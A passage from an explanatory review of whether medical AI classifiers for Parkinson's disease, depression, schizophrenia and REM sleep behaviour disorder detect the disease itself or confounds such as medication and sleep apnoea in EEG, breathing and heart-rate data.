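Kurbatskaya and colleagues reason that a model that had learned to recognize the disease itself should be equally accurate whether or not patients had taken their medication. They conclude that the model trained on medicated patients relied too heavily on drug-related features. They suggest that the other model may be more robust, because its accuracy was about the same for patients on and off medication.

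The fall in recall from 68.1% to 58.6% is consistent with the model relying partly on the drug, but the test set had only 24 or 25 people (30% of 81). If it had 12 patients and 13 controls, the results closely match a model that recognised 8 of the 12 patients on medication and 7 of the same 12 off it, and correctly classified 12 of the 13 controls. The drop would then be a net difference of one patient. The paper reports p < 0.0001 for it, but a difference that small cannot be statistically significant. The test presumably compared the 100 random resamples of the test set that Kurbatskaya and colleagues drew to estimate uncertainty, and with enough resamples even a trivial difference becomes significant.

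### Why a drug shortcut explains only part of the result

A model that detected only the drug would flag patients off medication about as often as controls. This model flagged about 8% of controls but 59% of patients off medication, so it must have used something that remained after a night without tablets.

The drug may still have been acting during the off-medication recordings. A neurologist in New Mexico and trained laboratory staff in San Diego scored each patient's movement problems on and off medication, using a scale where higher is worse. The average rose from 32.7 on medication to 39.3 off it in San Diego, but only from 23.4 to 24.8 in New Mexico, which supplied most of the patients. Either the New Mexico patients kept most of the drug's benefit after 15 hours, or they had been getting little benefit from it. Some dopamine drugs also act for longer than levodopa. If enough of the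 drug's effect remained in the off-medication recordings, a model that detected only the drug could have worked on both sets. However, a model trained on the off-medication recordings could then have learned to detect the same effect, but it did not.

Medication might also make the disease's own pattern easier to learn. Tremor adds muscle activity to the EEG, for example, so a drug that reduces tremor could make patients' recordings cleaner and more alike. Nobody has tested this explanation on these data.

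The model trained off medication may also just have been a poor one. Most of its disadvantage came from misclassifying healthy controls, whose recordings were identical in all four tests. It correctly classified only about 8 of the 13 controls, compared with 12 for the other model, while on patients off medication its recall was only about one patient lower (6 of 12 against 7). With fewer than 60 people to learn from and features chosen separately for each model, one unlucky choice could produce a gap like this. The stable accuracy that Kurbatskaya and colleagues take as a sign of robustness is therefore weak evidence, because random guessing would be equally stable.

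The AUROCs do not help distinguish between these explanations because they apparently come from the model's yes-or-no answers. Each one equals the average of recall and specificity, as in the earlier worked example of a model with only two possible scores. AUROCs from the model's continuous scores would show whether patients off medication still ranked above controls, even when they scored below the threshold. Repeating the random split many times would show how much the pattern depends on which dozen patients were in the test set.

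This evidence suggests but does not show that the model relied on dopamine medication. The evidence that it also used something other than the latest dose is somewhat stronger, because the model flagged about six more patients than it would have if it had detected only the drug.

### Other EEG studies of Parkinson's

A later analysis of the San Diego recordings makes it more plausible that band power partly reflects medication. Dougalis (2026), in *Interpretable Electrophysiological Features of Resting-State EEG Capture Cortical Network Dynamics*, trained a transformer on computed features instead of the raw signal and tested it on each person after training it on all the others. The feature set that best distinguished patients on medication from patients off it contained power, simple statistics and phase synchronisation, which measures how consistently the rhythms at two electrodes keep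 in step. A second set, with more complex measures such as the coupling between slow and fast rhythms, was competitive at distinguishing patients from controls.

All 145 features in the earlier study were measures of power, the type of feature that Dougalis found most informative about medication. Dougalis notes that previous studies found no consistent difference in beta or gamma power between patients and controls, which may help explain why the model trained off medication did so badly. Synchronisation in the theta band was persistently higher in patients, so it may be a direct effect of the disease. But both studies used the same 15 patients, so they do not confirm each other independently.

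Larger pretrained networks have not done much better on Parkinson's. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them (BENDR, Neuro-GPT and LaBraM) with two simpler classifiers on 11 clinical tasks, with no person in both the training and test data. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 0.5 at chance.

| Model | Type | Six Parkinson's datasets | Dataset kept out of training |
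|---|---|---|---|
| Support-vector machine | Simpler classifier | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Simpler classifier | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| BENDR | Deep network | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Neuro-GPT | Deep network | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| LaBraM | Deep network | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The second test had only 39 recordings (26 from patients and 13 from controls), so the differences between models in that column mean little. Even the best scores are far below the accuracies above 95% that papers on Parkinson's and EEG often report. Leakage probably inflated many of those reported accuracies.

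The benchmark does not address medication. According to its appendix, four of the six studies, including the New Mexico study, recorded at least some patients both on and off their drugs. In the largest dataset, most patients were on medication. Kastrati and colleagues label all of these recordings "Parkinson's" and report one combined score. They could easily add separate scores for recordings on and off medication, and they would have more patients for this than Kurbatskaya and colleagues had. Any drug shortcut in these networks must be weak, though, because no model here came close to the balanced accuracy of 0.85 that a perfectly readable drug trace gave in the worked example.

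### Detecting Parkinson's from breathing during sleep

The best-known deep network for Parkinson's uses a different signal, breathing during sleep. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled detection and assessment of Parkinson’s disease using nocturnal breathing signals*, trained it on single nights of breathing, recorded by a belt or by a radio sensor in the bedroom. Their data covered 7,671 people, 757 of whom had Parkinson's. The AUROC was 0.89 for belt recordings and 0.91 for radio recordings. It was 0.85 on 1,920 people from the Mayo Clinic, whose data were not used in development.

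Breathing can plausibly reveal Parkinson's, because the disease can damage the parts of the brainstem that control breathing and weaken the breathing muscles. Breathing also carries information about sleep. The network was trained to predict the sleeper's EEG power from breathing as a second task, and its performance fell sharply without that task. A drug that changes sleep could therefore leave a trace in breathing that the network can detect, as antidepressants do.

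Yang and colleagues tested most thoroughly for effects of the data source. They left one institution at a time out of training and tested the network on it. The AUROC was 0.86 on the Sleep Heart Health Study and 0.87 on MrOS, a study of older men. Both studies used belts. It was 0.88 and 0.89 on two home studies of Parkinson's, which had only 20 and 15 participants. The paper also gives figures of 0.92 and 0.97 for home recordings from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital, but these are hard to interpret because neither set included anyone with Parkinson's, and an AUROC needs both cases and controls.

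Yang and colleagues conclude that the network's accuracy does not come from recognising institutions. The Mayo result supports this conclusion, because the patients and controls there came from the same sleep centre in roughly the same period. But testing at another hospital does not rule out a drug shortcut, because neurologists everywhere prescribe much the same drugs for Parkinson's.

The Sleep Heart Health Study did not record Parkinson's diagnoses separately, so Yang and colleagues counted people as having the disease if they took drugs for it. All 13 cases were therefore on medication, and anyone with untreated disease counted as a control. In the Massachusetts General dataset, patients recorded with a belt also had to be on a stable drug regimen to take part. At the Mayo Clinic, patients were labeled using diagnosis codes in their records, so most of the 644 patients there had probably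 started treatment too.

The paper directly checks the effect of medication only for tracking the disease over time. The network's severity estimate rose significantly over six and twelve months in about a dozen patients, and it still rose when Yang and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment had changed (p = 0.049 and 0.032). Changes in treatment are therefore unlikely to explain the rise, but this result does not show how the network detects Parkinson's. Separate AUROCs for treated and untreated patients would help show that, but the article does not report them.

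The severity estimates also do not establish whether the network detects the disease or the medication. Their correlation with a standard clinical score was 0.94, but this was calculated across 25 patients and 28 controls together, and a model that only separated the two groups would also produce a high correlation. Doctors also tend to raise the dose as the disease advances, so a network that responded to the drug could appear to measure severity.

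Sleep apnoea is another possible shortcut. *The role of polysomnography in Parkinson's disease* lists it among the most common sleep disorders in people with Parkinson's, up to 80% of whom have a sleep disorder. Yang and colleagues did not report results by severity of apnoea. From part of their data, a network could have learned that heavily disturbed breathing means no Parkinson's. The 27 belt-recorded patients in the Massachusetts General dataset came from a study at two other centres that excluded anyone with more than 15 breathing pauses or reductions an hour, while the 120 controls had come to the hospital's own sleep laboratory, where apnoea is common and no such limit applied. These 27 patients made up almost a third of the belt-recorded patients available for training.

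The Mayo test reduces this concern without removing it. Both groups had come for a sleep study, so apnoea alone is unlikely to explain an AUROC of 0.85. But doctors may have referred them for different reasons. Many controls probably came for suspected apnoea, while some patients may have come because they acted out their dreams, a sign of REM sleep behaviour disorder.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the network responds to brain disease in general. The network distinguished 57 people with Parkinson's disease from 91 with Alzheimer's disease with an AUROC of 0.90, which suggests that it detects more than general signs of illness. For participants from the Sleep Heart Health Study, however, both labels were based on medication use, so the test compared people on Parkinson's drugs with people on Alzheimer's drugs.

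Later descriptions of the work tend to repeat the main results without these details. The review *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease* reports a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 83% in 99 participants. All the radio datasets combined had 99 people, but the test that produced these percentages used 53.

### People recorded before their diagnosis

Yang and colleagues' strongest evidence against a pure drug shortcut comes from men who did not yet have a diagnosis. MrOS recorded its participants at two visits about six years apart, and twelve men reported a Parkinson's diagnosis only at the second. Yang and colleagues compared these men's first-visit recordings with those of 476 men of similar age who had no diagnosis at either visit. The twelve men had much higher scores (p = 4.27 × 10⁻⁶), and the network classified nine of them as having Parkinson's.

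The article does not report an AUROC for this comparison, but the p-value allows a rough estimate because it comes from a rank test whose statistic is a rescaled AUROC. If the true AUROC were 0.5, the measured AUROC for groups of 12 and 476 would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.084. The p-value corresponds to 4.45 standard deviations, so the AUROC was about 0.5 + 4.45 × 0.084, or 0.87. This is about as high as the AUROC for people who already had a diagnosis.

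Men without a diagnosis have little reason to take levodopa, so the network cannot have depended entirely on drugs for Parkinson's. It may still use levodopa as an additional cue in treated patients. With only twelve men, the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for nine out of twelve runs from about 43% to 95%.

Other drugs remain a possibility. Depression, poor sleep and restless legs often appear years before the movement problems, and doctors treat all three. Some of the drugs for restless legs are dopamine drugs also used for Parkinson's. A man could therefore be taking an antidepressant, or even a dopamine drug, at the first visit without a diagnosis of Parkinson's. Comorbidities could contribute in the same way. Comparing the future patients with controls who took the same drugs would test this, but twelve cases are too few to divide further.

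A much larger model has since produced a similar result. In *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2*, Thapa, Sun and colleagues (2026) predicted later diagnoses from one night of polysomnography together with age, sex and body mass index. For each disease, they excluded people diagnosed before the recording or within seven days of it. They report the C-index, which resembles the AUROC but takes time into account. It is the probability that, of two people, the one diagnosed sooner had the higher predicted risk. For Parkinson's over the next six years, the C-index was 0.92 at Stanford and 0.85 in a second health system. In both, adding the sleep recording improved the prediction over age, sex and body mass index alone.

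This supports the view that a night's sleep contains signs of Parkinson's before most patients start treatment. It is not a strict replication, because SleepFM-2 uses brain, heart and muscle signals as well as breathing, and Thapa and colleagues trained its final stage separately in each health system. It is also less clear how specific those signs are to Parkinson's. After Thapa and colleagues removed the contribution of age, sex and body mass index, a single component still accounted for about 56% of the variation in the model's risk scores across 939 conditions, and people who scored high on it had raised predicted risks for nearly all of those conditions.

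Even with the seven-day limit, some of the people the study counts as future patients may already have been taking levodopa on the night of the recording. Hospital records can lag behind treatment, for instance when a neurologist elsewhere made the diagnosis and prescribed the drug months before the hospital entered a code. Counting only diagnoses made at least a year after the recording would exclude many of these people, but it would also leave fewer cases.

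## Depression and schizophrenia models and psychiatric medication

Psychiatric patients can rarely stop their drugs for a recording the way a patient with Parkinson's disease can skip levodopa overnight. Stopping can bring the illness back, and it can also alter the recording, as when REM sleep rebounds after antidepressants are withdrawn. Most studies therefore record patients on their usual medication. The controls are usually volunteers with no psychiatric history, who have little reason to take the same drugs, so the data contain few untreated patients and few treated controls, much as in the epilepsy study.

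Psychiatric drugs and illnesses tend to alter the same features. Researchers have linked both depression and antidepressants to a less variable heartbeat, later REM sleep and a faster sleep EEG. Doctors also prescribe the same drug for different illnesses, such as SSRIs for depression and anxiety, so a model that detected the drug could confuse the two illnesses even among treated patients.

### The dispute over heart-rate variability

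The time between heartbeats varies even at rest, partly because the vagus nerve slows the heart more when a person breathes out than when they breathe in. Researchers measure this heart-rate variability in several ways. SDNN is the standard deviation of the intervals between normal beats, and RMSSD reflects how much each interval differs from the next. Respiratory sinus arrhythmia (RSA) is the longest interval while breathing out minus the shortest while breathing in. Low variability predicts heart disease, and many studies have found it in people with depression.

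In *Association between major depressive disorder and heart rate variability*, Licht, de Geus and colleagues (2008) examined whether antidepressants could explain the link between depression and low heart rate variability. They used portable heart recordings of about an hour and a half from 2,373 participants in the Netherlands Study of Depression and Anxiety, of whom 1,075 had current depression, 774 had recovered from it and 524 were controls. Both depression groups had lower variability than the controls, by 0.125 to 0.269 standard deviations. The difference was not reduced by adjusting for anxiety and lifestyle, but adjusting for psychiatric drugs removed it for one measure of variability (SDNN) and greatly weakened it for another (RSA).

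A difference of 0.269 standard deviations corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.58 by the formula given earlier for two normal distributions. Depressed people on antidepressants differed from controls and from unmedicated depressed people by 0.207 to 0.862 standard deviations, or AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.73. A model trained on these measurements could therefore gain more from detecting some of the drugs than from detecting depression.

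A comparison at one point in time cannot show that the drugs caused the difference, because people who take antidepressants may be more ill. *Longitudinal evidence for unfavorable effects of antidepressants on heart rate variability* (2010) followed 2,114 participants from the same cohort for two years. RSA fell in people who started an antidepressant, compared with people who never took one, and moved back towards normal in people who stopped. This is better evidence of a drug effect, but people tend to start treatment when they get worse and stop when they recover, so the illness may have changed too.

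The differences between drugs are harder to attribute to the illness. *The association of depression and anxiety with cardiac autonomic activity* (Hu, Milaneschi and colleagues, 2019) analysed 6,994 observations from the Dutch cohort over nine years. After adjustment for age, sex and current depression or anxiety, RSA was about 48% lower in people on tricyclics, 26% lower in people on SNRIs and 14% lower in people on SSRIs. Heart rate was about ten beats a minute higher with tricyclics and three higher with SNRIs, but one lower with SSRIs. Greater severity alone is unlikely to raise heart rate in one group and lower it in another.

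RSA was about 5% lower in people with current depression or anxiety, but the difference vanished after adjustment for antidepressants (p = 0.67). Only about a quarter of the participants took antidepressants at the first visit, so even a minority of treated people can produce an apparent effect of the illness. Hu and colleagues also found no evidence of a genetic correlation between depression and heart-rate variability.

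*Antidepressants strongly influence the relationship between depression and heart rate variability* (O'Regan, Kenny and colleagues, 2014) reports on an Irish study of people aged 50 and over. The study included treated and untreated people both with and without depression, an overlap that most psychiatric datasets lack.

| | Not on an antidepressant | On an antidepressant |
|---|---|---|
| Not depressed | 41 ms (4,107 people) | 33 ms (185 people) |
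| Depressed | 39 ms (317 people) | 35 ms (80 people) |

*Average SDNN during paced breathing, before adjustment, converted from the published logarithms on the assumption that they are to base 10.*

People on antidepressants had lower variability whether or not they were depressed, while depressed people not taking them did not differ significantly from controls. The two depressed groups had similar symptom scores (22 without an antidepressant and 25 with one), so the untreated group was not much less ill.

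The weakness of this study is that it identified depression with a questionnaire. O'Regan and colleagues cite a specificity of 88% for the questionnaire's cut-off in older people. At that rate, it would flag about 530 of the 4,424 people not on antidepressants even if none of them had major depression. It flagged only 317, so the specificity must have been higher here, but many of the 317 may still not have had the disorder. Including them would make any real effect of depression look smaller. The 185 treated people without current depression may also have had it in the past.

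### Evidence from unmedicated patients

Kemp, Quintana and colleagues (2012) found low heart rate variability in depressed patients who were not taking antidepressants. *Depression, Comorbid Anxiety Disorders, and Heart Rate Variability* compared 73 patients with 94 controls of similar age and sex, all without serious physical illness. About 70% of the patients had never taken an antidepressant, and the rest had stopped for at least five half-lives, long enough for about 97% of the drug to leave the body. Compared with controls, the patients' RMSSD was 0.48 standard deviations lower and their SDNN was 0.29 standard deviations lower, though the SDNN difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

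Kemp and colleagues argue that choosing unmedicated, physically healthy participants is safer than recruiting everyone and adjusting for their drugs afterwards, as Licht and colleagues did. Adjustment can fail when treated and untreated patients differ in unmeasured ways. But depressed people who are unmedicated and otherwise healthy are not typical of those in clinics.

The result may also be due more to a comorbidity than to depression. The largest reduction, 0.84 standard deviations in RMSSD, was in the 24 patients who also had generalised anxiety disorder. The 24 patients without an anxiety disorder did not differ significantly from controls, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a group that small. A Brazilian study of 15,105 people, *Effects of Depression, Anxiety, Comorbidity, and Antidepressants on Resting-State Heart Rate*, partly supports both sides. Variability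 was clearly lower in people on antidepressants, and generalised anxiety was the only psychiatric disorder with a robust effect, which was small.

*A meta-analysis of heart rate variability in major depression* (Koch, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2019) provides the strongest evidence that depression itself affects heart rate variability. It combined 21 studies of 2,250 patients and 1,982 controls, and excluded studies of patients on antidepressants or with heart disease. Compared with controls, patients had lower SDNN (by 0.27 standard deviations), RMSSD (by 0.46) and high-frequency variability, which reflects vagus nerve activity (by 0.32). The SDNN and RMSSD estimates each came from fewer than 400 patients. The high-frequency estimate used far more, but three of its 13 studies carried 82% of the weight, so it depends heavily on how those three recruited participants.

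If the true difference in SDNN were 0.27 standard deviations, the Irish study should have detected it, because with 317 depressed people and 4,107 controls, a difference of that size would be more than four times the standard error. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why it did not, but age, the questionnaire and differences in recruitment might.

Studies also disagree about how SSRIs affect heart rate variability. An earlier meta-analysis by Kemp's group, *Impact of depression and antidepressant treatment on heart rate variability* (2010), found that tricyclics lowered variability but SSRIs had no significant effect, even when patients responded to treatment. *Evolution of Heart Rate Variability and Heart Rate Turbulence* even reports improvement in 78 patients with newly diagnosed depression after one and six months on SSRIs. All of these patients took SSRIs, so recovery from depression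 could have outweighed any harmful effect of the drugs.

*Are antidepressants good for the soul but bad for the matter?* (Brunoni, Lotufo and Benseñor, 2012), a letter in the same dispute, proposed separating the two effects by using brain stimulation, which involves no drugs. O'Regan and colleagues describe a trial by Brunoni's group that compared stimulation with the SSRI sertraline. Depressed patients had lower variability than controls, and neither treatment changed it, even though symptoms resolved. This suggests that low variability is a lasting trait of people prone to depression, and it counts against a strong effect of sertraline, at least over the length of the trial.

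The two sides agree that tricyclics reduce heart-rate variability, but disagree about SSRIs and about how large the difference is in unmedicated patients. A 2026 review, *Resting State Heart Rate Variability in Depression*, still raises the possibility that low variability is a marker of antidepressant use. Even Koch's estimates correspond to AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.63 for single measures. A depression model that does much better from heart-rate variability may have combined several weak signs of the illness, but it may also have learned to detect medication from its training data.

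### Heart rate during sleep as a marker of depression

A drug shortcut is possible in *Using heart rate profiles during sleep as a biomarker of depression* (2019). Of the 664 patients with depression in its training sample, 542 (81.6%) took at least one psychotropic drug, as did 69 of the 87 patients (79.3%) in the test sample. SSRIs were the most common type in the training sample (36.0% of patients), followed by SNRIs (28.6%).

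Both types were associated with lower RSA in the Dutch cohort, and SNRIs with a faster heartbeat, so a model that analyses heart rate could plausibly detect them. Mirzazadeh and colleagues showed that a deep network can detect antidepressants from a night of breathing, and breathing and heart rate are closely linked during sleep.

A rule that flagged everyone on a psychotropic drug, and nobody else, would identify 79.3% of the patients in the test sample. If none of the controls took such a drug, the rule's AUROC would be 0.90. If 10% of them did, it would be 0.85. Testing on new people would not reveal that a model followed this rule, because the share of medicated patients was almost the same in both samples.

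Testing the model on unmedicated patients would be more informative, but the test sample had only 18. If the model recognised 14 of them, or 78%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 94%. The training sample had 122 unmedicated patients, so researchers could get a more precise estimate by training the model several times and testing it each time on a different held-out part of that sample. They would also need to compare treated patients with controls on the same drugs. The medication figures alone cannot show whether the model relied on signs of medication.

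### EEG changes without antidepressants

Sleep recordings provide better evidence that some changes associated with depression also occur without antidepressants. Ujma and Bódizs studied 3,086 older American men, using a questionnaire to measure depressive symptoms. Among men who reported no antidepressant use, those with more symptoms reached REM sleep later and had less of it. Their sleep EEG also showed less slow activity and more fast activity. Men on SSRIs had the same pattern.

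The two patterns were not identical. Depressive symptoms, but not antidepressants, were associated with more time awake during the night, less efficient sleep and relatively more alpha activity. The changes in REM sleep were more pronounced with antidepressants. A network trained to detect depression from sleep could therefore use signs of the illness, signs of the drug, or features that both affect. Removing everything that correlates with SSRI use would probably also remove some information about depression.

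Ujma and Bódizs describe the men who reported no antidepressant use as antidepressant-naive, but the study recorded the medicines participants took regularly at the time. Some of these men may have taken antidepressants before, and others may have been on different psychiatric drugs. All participants were older men. The study did not train a classifier, so it does not measure how well anyone could diagnose depression from these changes.

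The faster sleep EEG was not specific to depression either. Ujma and Bódizs found a similar pattern in men with Parkinson's disease or atrial fibrillation, and in men on drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Among antidepressants, only SSRIs were associated with the faster EEG, although tricyclics and trazodone changed the stages of sleep. The SSRI users may have had a different form of depression, so this contrast does not prove that SSRIs caused the faster EEG.

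The same researchers could separate the effect of benzodiazepines from that of the condition they treat more directly, because 34 of the 134 men taking them had a diagnosed sleep disorder and 100 did not. If the disorder had caused the EEG changes, they should have been stronger in the 34. The two groups did not differ significantly, which supports a drug effect, although 34 men are too few to rule out a small contribution from the disorder.

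The evidence from waking EEG is weaker. Mitsukura, Tazawa and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of single-channel electroencephalogram in depression during conversation with noise reduction technology*, recorded 40 patients with one forehead electrode during clinical interviews of about 40 minutes and compared them with 40 healthy people. The patients had more power at 3 and 4 hertz and at 10 hertz and above. Differences remained between "non-medicated" patients and controls, and Mitsukura and colleagues concluded that the illness had a greater effect than treatment.

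But "non-medicated" here means not taking one particular class of drug. The researchers split the patients separately by use of antidepressants, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. A patient in the group without antipsychotics could still be taking an antidepressant and a benzodiazepine. Only five patients took no antidepressant, so at most five took none of the three classes. Because 27 of the 40 patients took a benzodiazepine, and these drugs increase beta power, medication could account for part of the increase in fast activity.

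Thirteen recordings from patients with few or no remaining symptoms also differed from the controls between 8 and 19 hertz. The difference could reflect a lasting trait or continuing medication. It could also come from differences in recording, because the researchers took their control data from separate work. The patients were also seven years older than the controls on average. The paper gives a p-value of 0.62 for this gap, but the reported averages and standard deviations imply about 0.02. These problems make the study poor evidence either for or against a drug shortcut. Like the study by Ujma and Bódizs, it compared groups and did not test a classifier.

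### Antipsychotics and schizophrenia classifiers

Studies of schizophrenia do train classifiers, and often report high accuracy. In *Wavelet Scattering Transform for Interpretable Schizophrenia Biomarker Discovery and Classification*, Tawhid, Rafe and colleagues (2026) used public EEG recordings from 45 adolescents with symptoms of schizophrenia and 39 healthy controls. They computed 5,632 features per segment that measure the strength of each frequency band and how it fluctuates over time. Their best model was a random forest, which they tested on each person after training it on all the others.

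The random forest classified 90.5% of the participants correctly (43 of 45 patients and 33 of 39 controls), with an AUROC of 0.93. Testing on new people rules out the most common form of leakage. Tawhid and colleagues do not report separate accuracies for medicated and unmedicated patients, or relate the model's scores to antipsychotic dose, so a drug shortcut is possible but not demonstrated. The high accuracy did not depend on deep learning, since a deep network in a 2026 study they list reached 74.0% on a dataset with the same numbers of patients and controls.

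There is some evidence that the model was not just detecting the slowing caused by antipsychotics. None of the 1,255 features that differed significantly between patients and controls were in the delta or theta bands. About 58% were in the gamma band, and nearly all were weaker in patients. However, a separate statistical test identified these features. The random forest received all 5,632 features, including those in the delta and theta bands, and could have used combinations of features that did not differ significantly on their own.

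Tawhid and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions about the gamma band. They present the fast features as more robust than the slow ones, which they say depend on medication. They then call for studies of unmedicated patients because antipsychotics can also alter gamma activity. If so, the drugs might explain the most common type of feature in their results.

Comparing schizophrenia with another treated illness makes a drug shortcut less useful. Tawhid and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hwang and colleagues that distinguished 65 people with schizophrenia from 49 with bipolar disorder, for which doctors also prescribe antipsychotics. A support-vector machine was correct 78.9% of the time, against 57% for always guessing schizophrenia. Drug effects could explain why this accuracy is lower than in comparisons with healthy people, but so could similarities between the two illnesses. Drugs such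 as lithium, a common treatment for bipolar disorder, could also supply a new shortcut.

Testing on patients recorded during a first episode of psychosis, before treatment, would be more direct. A model that relied on the effects of antipsychotics should miss many of these patients. But they are also younger and at an earlier stage of illness than most patients in research datasets, so lower accuracy alone would not prove that the model had used drug effects. Researchers would need to compare them with treated patients of similar age and severity.

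A correlation between dose and the model's score would be ambiguous too, because sicker patients often take more of a drug. Recording the same patients before and after a change of drug, as MacCrimmon and colleagues did with clozapine, avoids part of this problem. If a schizophrenia classifier gave these patients higher scores after the change to clozapine, even though their symptoms had improved, it would most likely be responding to the drug.

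## Sleep-disordered breathing and other mimics in sleep recordings

Sleep-disordered breathing, like medication, is a clinical confound in sleep recordings. It is common, often undiagnosed, and affects every signal that polysomnography records. A network can therefore use it as a cue for any disease that tends to accompany it.

### How apnoea changes a night's recording

In obstructive sleep apnoea, the muscles that hold the throat open relax too far during sleep and the airway closes. Gabryelska, Roguski and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence of obstructive sleep apnoea in REM behaviour disorder*, define it as a halt in airflow of at least ten seconds while the sleeper keeps trying to breathe. During the pause, blood oxygen falls and the heart usually slows. The brain then rouses for a few seconds, often without the sleeper noticing, and the EEG speeds up. The throat muscles tighten, the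 airway opens, and the sleeper gasps and may kick or turn over. The heart speeds up, blood oxygen recovers and sleep resumes until the airway closes again. A person with 30 events an hour goes through this cycle about 200 times a night.

Such interrupted sleep is lighter, with less slow-wave sleep. The pauses are often worse in REM sleep, when muscles are most relaxed, so REM sleep tends to be broken into short pieces. Leaving the breathing signals out of a network's input would not remove the confound, because the EEG, ECG and muscle signals all carry traces of apnoea. Treatment also changes the recording. Continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP), a machine that blows air through a mask to hold the airway open, prevents most of the events, and REM sleep can rebound when a patient first uses it.

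Apnoea accompanies other illnesses for several reasons. Age and obesity make the airway more likely to collapse, and they also raise the risk of heart disease, stroke and dementia. Apnoea may contribute to these illnesses too. Repeated drops in oxygen and surges in heart rate strain the circulation, and some researchers think that broken sleep and low oxygen make misfolded proteins build up faster in the brain. Conversely, heart failure can disturb breathing during sleep. Whichever explanation is right, apnoea is correlated with these illnesses in the data used to train a network to predict them.

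### REM sleep behaviour disorder and its mimics

During normal REM sleep, the brainstem blocks signals to the muscles, so people lie almost still while they dream. In REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD), this block fails and people kick, punch or shout as they act out their dreams. Doctors diagnose RBD from a history of such behaviour and polysomnography that shows too much muscle activity in REM sleep. *Isolated REM Sleep Behaviour Disorder* (Cesari, Brink-Kjaer and colleagues, 2025) reports a prevalence close to 1% in studies that confirmed the diagnosis with a sleep recording.

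RBD is rare but important because it is often an early sign of Parkinson's disease or a related brain disease. Gabryelska and colleagues report that almost two-thirds of patients with no other apparent cause later develop Parkinson's or dementia, and more recent estimates are 80 to 90% within 10 to 15 years. Apnoea can produce behaviour similar to that seen in RBD, and antidepressants can produce the muscle activity that is its other defining feature.

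*Innsbruck REM Sleep Behavior Disorder Inventory may distinguish abnormal nocturnal movements* (Benbir Şenel, Kısabay Ak and colleagues, 2025) compared 51 people with RBD and 54 with apnoea at 13 Turkish sleep centres. Nineteen of those with apnoea (35%) also behaved abnormally at night, but they did so as they roused from a breathing event. Only one of the 54 had excess muscle activity in REM sleep, and only in the limbs. Apnoea therefore produced similar behaviour without the loss of muscle relaxation that underlies RBD. The study excluded people whose RBD was due to antidepressants, so it does not show how well muscle activity separates the two conditions in an ordinary clinic.

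The distinction is hard to make from a patient's history. *Optimizing Sleep Disorder Diagnosis in Underserved Regions* reviewed 43 people referred to a Brazilian hospital with suspected RBD. Sleep studies confirmed the disorder in 21, and 20 of the 43 had moderate or severe apnoea.

Many people with RBD also have sleep apnoea. Of 120 patients with RBD at a sleep centre in Edinburgh, Gabryelska and colleagues found that 107 (89%) had at least five breathing events an hour and 54% had at least 15. The link between the conditions may be weaker than these figures suggest, because 85% of the patients were men, and apnoea is very common in men. The paper cites population estimates that about 50% of men and 23% of women have at least 15 events an hour. At those rates, a general sample with the same proportion of men would have a rate of about 46%, compared with 54% in Edinburgh.

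The choice of controls determines how apnoea can serve as a shortcut for RBD. If researchers recruit healthy volunteers and exclude anyone with a sleep disorder, apnoea will occur almost only in the cases, and a network can learn to use it as a sign of RBD. If the controls are ordinary sleep-clinic patients, most may have apnoea, and a network can learn to use it as evidence against RBD. Part of the training data for the breathing-based Parkinson's network had a similar imbalance.

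In Edinburgh, 24 patients who used CPAP answered a question about whether it had improved their RBD symptoms, and 11 said it had. Apnoea may have been causing some of the behaviour, or making true RBD worse by breaking up sleep. The evidence is weak because there was no comparison group, patients judged their own symptoms, and some were also taking drugs for RBD.

Clonazepam, a benzodiazepine, is another possible shortcut. Half of the 72 patients who returned the questionnaire took it. Hartmann and colleagues found that benzodiazepines are associated with more EEG power in the sleep-spindle range, so a network trained on treated patients could detect clonazepam instead of RBD. Clonazepam can also relax the throat muscles and worsen apnoea, which would give the network a second way to detect the drug.

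### Antidepressants and muscle activity in REM sleep

El Ahdab and colleagues measured this muscle activity in 1,474 sleep studies at the Cleveland Clinic. Sleep neurologists scored REM sleep by hand in 30-second stretches, using recordings from chin and forearm electrodes. They left out any stretch during a breathing event or within 30 seconds of one, so arousals from apnoea are unlikely to explain the results. A patient met the recording criterion for RBD if more than 27% of the stretches had excess muscle activity.

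| Antidepressant | Patients | Average share of REM sleep with excess muscle activity | Patients above the 27% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 9.7% | 11.4% |
| SSRI only | 377 | 13.8% | 15.6% |
| SNRI only | 171 | 17.4% | 25.1% |
| Tricyclic only | 32 | 8.0% | 6.3% |

*Another 42 patients took drugs from two classes.*

After adjustment for age, sex, body mass index and race, the average was 3.4 percentage points higher with SSRIs and 6.7 points higher with SNRIs than with no antidepressant. Tricyclics made no significant difference, but with only 32 patients the confidence interval ran from 9.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

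These percentages do not apply to antidepressant users in general, because the clinic scored muscle activity only when something suggested unusual behaviour in sleep or when a technician had noticed muscle activity in at least 10% of REM sleep. El Ahdab and colleagues also lacked data on other illnesses and on treatments for RBD such as melatonin. Depression itself could account for part of the difference.

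An earlier trial that they describe gives better evidence that the drug is responsible. In 31 people with depression who started the SSRI sertraline, the share of REM sleep with excess chin activity rose from 3.4% to 11.4% over eight weeks, but none of them acted out their dreams on video. In another study, 12.2% of 1,444 antidepressant users had some excess muscle activity in REM sleep, but only 0.48% had RBD. Antidepressants can therefore cause excess muscle activity in REM sleep without causing RBD.

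Measuring muscle activity more accurately would not solve this problem, because the activity is real. A perfect automatic scorer would give the same results as the neurologists, who found that 118 of the 215 patients above the cut-off (55%) were on an antidepressant, compared with 42% of the whole sample.

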